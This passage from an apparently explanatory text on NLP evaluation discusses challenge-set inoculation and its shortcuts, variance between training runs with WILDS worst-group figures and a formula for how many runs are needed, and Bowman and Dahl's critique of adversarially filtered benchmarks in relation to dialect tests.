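| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% | Score stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Hardly closes | Unchanged |
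| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence | Hardly closes | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses sentences that require comparing quantities | 100 examples close all of it | Score falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | 400 examples close over 60% | Score falls |

The figures are for the models that needed the fewest examples. For the first two sets, 100 examples are less than 0.03% of the original training data, so a tiny omission in that data had made the models look as if they did not understand negation. The length mismatch gap was only 2.5 points for the better model, so that set was not very challenging.

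The result on numerical reasoning does not show that the model learned arithmetic, since 100 sentences are too few to teach it. Liu and colleagues found that about a third of the examples contain "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those are labeled "neutral". Three simple rules label over 80% of the set correctly. On Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence is always the last one, so a model can learn to ignore the end of the passage. A gap that closes quickly may therefore mean that the challenge set has a shortcut.

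*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence? (2021)* later found similar side effects when it fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100, 200 and 300 altered examples of a task about information in tables. The score rose on altered examples but fell on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation (2024)* uses the method to improve models rather than diagnose them, and tries to keep them from overfitting to the peculiarities of the challenge set.

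The models in the 2019 experiment are far weaker than current ones, so the table is weak evidence of what is hard for a language model today. The method still applies to small classifiers that companies train themselves. To find out why a genre classifier fails on natural Arabic, a developer could fine-tune it on 100 natural texts from the development genres and test it on other natural texts. If dialect is the concern, the 100 texts should be in the dialect and belong to genres that the classifier was already trained on.

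Inoculation needs two precautions. The first is a control group that receives the same number of additional examples from the ordinary data. In the disinformation tests on rewritten English, a few standard English examples in the prompt closed much more of one model's dialect gap than dialect examples did, so the model had probably learned how to answer and nothing about the dialect. The second precaution is to keep the test genres unseen, since a few labelled examples of a new genre turn it into a seen one. A designer can fine-tune on examples from half of the new genres and test on the other half. An improvement would then mean that the classifier had become better at using definitions or at reading natural text, because it had no examples of the test genres.

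### Variation between training runs

Training the same classifier twice produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Their scores usually differ little on ordinary test sets but can differ a lot on the hard parts of a test, and *WILDS* reports the standard deviation over at least three runs for both.

| Task | Average accuracy over all texts | Accuracy on the hard part |
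|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic online comments | 92.2 (standard deviation 0.1) | 56.0 (standard deviation 3.6), on the worst-scoring group of comments |
| Predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews | 71.9 (standard deviation 0.1) | 53.8 (standard deviation 0.8), for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

The standard deviation for toxic comments was 36 times larger on the worst group than overall. One likely explanation is that the training data determine how the model treats common kinds of text, but several ways of treating rare kinds fit the data almost equally well, so the one a model learns depends on chance. Results on small groups also vary more because each text has a larger effect on the result.

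If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, which is 5.1 points for σ = 3.6. Two methods that are equally good could easily appear seven points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

runs of each method. For a difference of five points on the worst group, that comes to eight or nine runs. For the same difference in average accuracy, one run is plenty. Reporting the best of three runs instead of their mean would add about three points to the worst-group score, and nothing noticeable to the average.

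Scores on unseen labels vary in the same way, as they did across the two runs of the older Ru-Jev recipe. Testing one model on an unseen dialect or label measures only that model, and another training run of the same recipe may behave differently.

AraGenre has one final score per entry. Thaka finished 1.8 points ahead of HP, which was 1.6 ahead of NAMAA. Randomness in training affects HP's encoders. A prompted language model can also vary if it samples its answers, which is presumably why NAMAA took three answers and voted. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the order of the top three would hold. Their lead of almost ten points over the fourth team is much less likely to be due to chance.

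### Whether deliberately hard tests are worth having

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to replacing ordinary benchmarks with test sets on which current models are bound to fail. They mainly criticize adversarial filtering, in which designers collect candidate examples, run a model on them and keep those it gets wrong. A low score on such a set is guaranteed, so it does not show how good the model is. The method also removes examples that test skills the reference model already has, even if those skills are essential to the task.

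Building a test set from one model's errors also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 90% of 1,000 texts right, and their errors are unrelated. If the designer keeps only the 100 texts that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although they are equally good. This gives researchers a reason to build models that are, in Bowman and Dahl's words, "different without being better". *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair (2021)* also raises this concern.

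Bowman and Dahl want to improve ordinary test sets instead, with examples that cover the full range of the task, reliable labels, more texts and measures of social bias. Dynabench, which presents a platform where people write examples to fool a model, argues that models quickly reach the top of ordinary benchmarks, that the data contain shortcuts, and that researchers overfit to the benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl accept most of these complaints but disagree about the remedy.

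Bowman and Dahl's own remedy is expensive. They estimate that telling a model with 98.0% accuracy from one with 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as telling 80% from 81%. Collecting ten judgements on each of 500,000 simple examples would cost over a million dollars. A small set of hard examples is much cheaper, and it shows more clearly whether a model has a known weakness. Bowman and Dahl accept that expert-written sets help diagnose particular failures, and they recommend additional test sets for social bias alongside the main one. But they oppose using such sets as the main measure of progress.

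Much of the objection does not apply to held-out dialects and labels. Nobody chose the Bavarian requests or the AraGenre texts because a particular model had failed on them. Bowman and Dahl also say that a benchmark should reflect the full range of language used in its domain, so if some customers write in Bavarian, a sample of their messages belongs in the ordinary test set.

Selection can still occur at a higher level, in the choice of datasets. The designers of *WILDS* included only datasets on which models lost a lot of accuracy, and left out real shifts that had caused little loss. The average drop in *WILDS* therefore overstates the effect of a typical change of source. A dialect benchmark would have the same problem if its designers excluded every dialect without a gap.

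If a dialect is rare, however, an ordinary test set can't replace a separate dialect test. When a share s of the messages is in the dialect, overall accuracy is lower than accuracy on the standard variety by s times the dialect gap. For a company with 2% Swiss German messages, the German intent classifier's gap of 41.2 points lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, which could easily go unnoticed in a test set of a few thousand messages.
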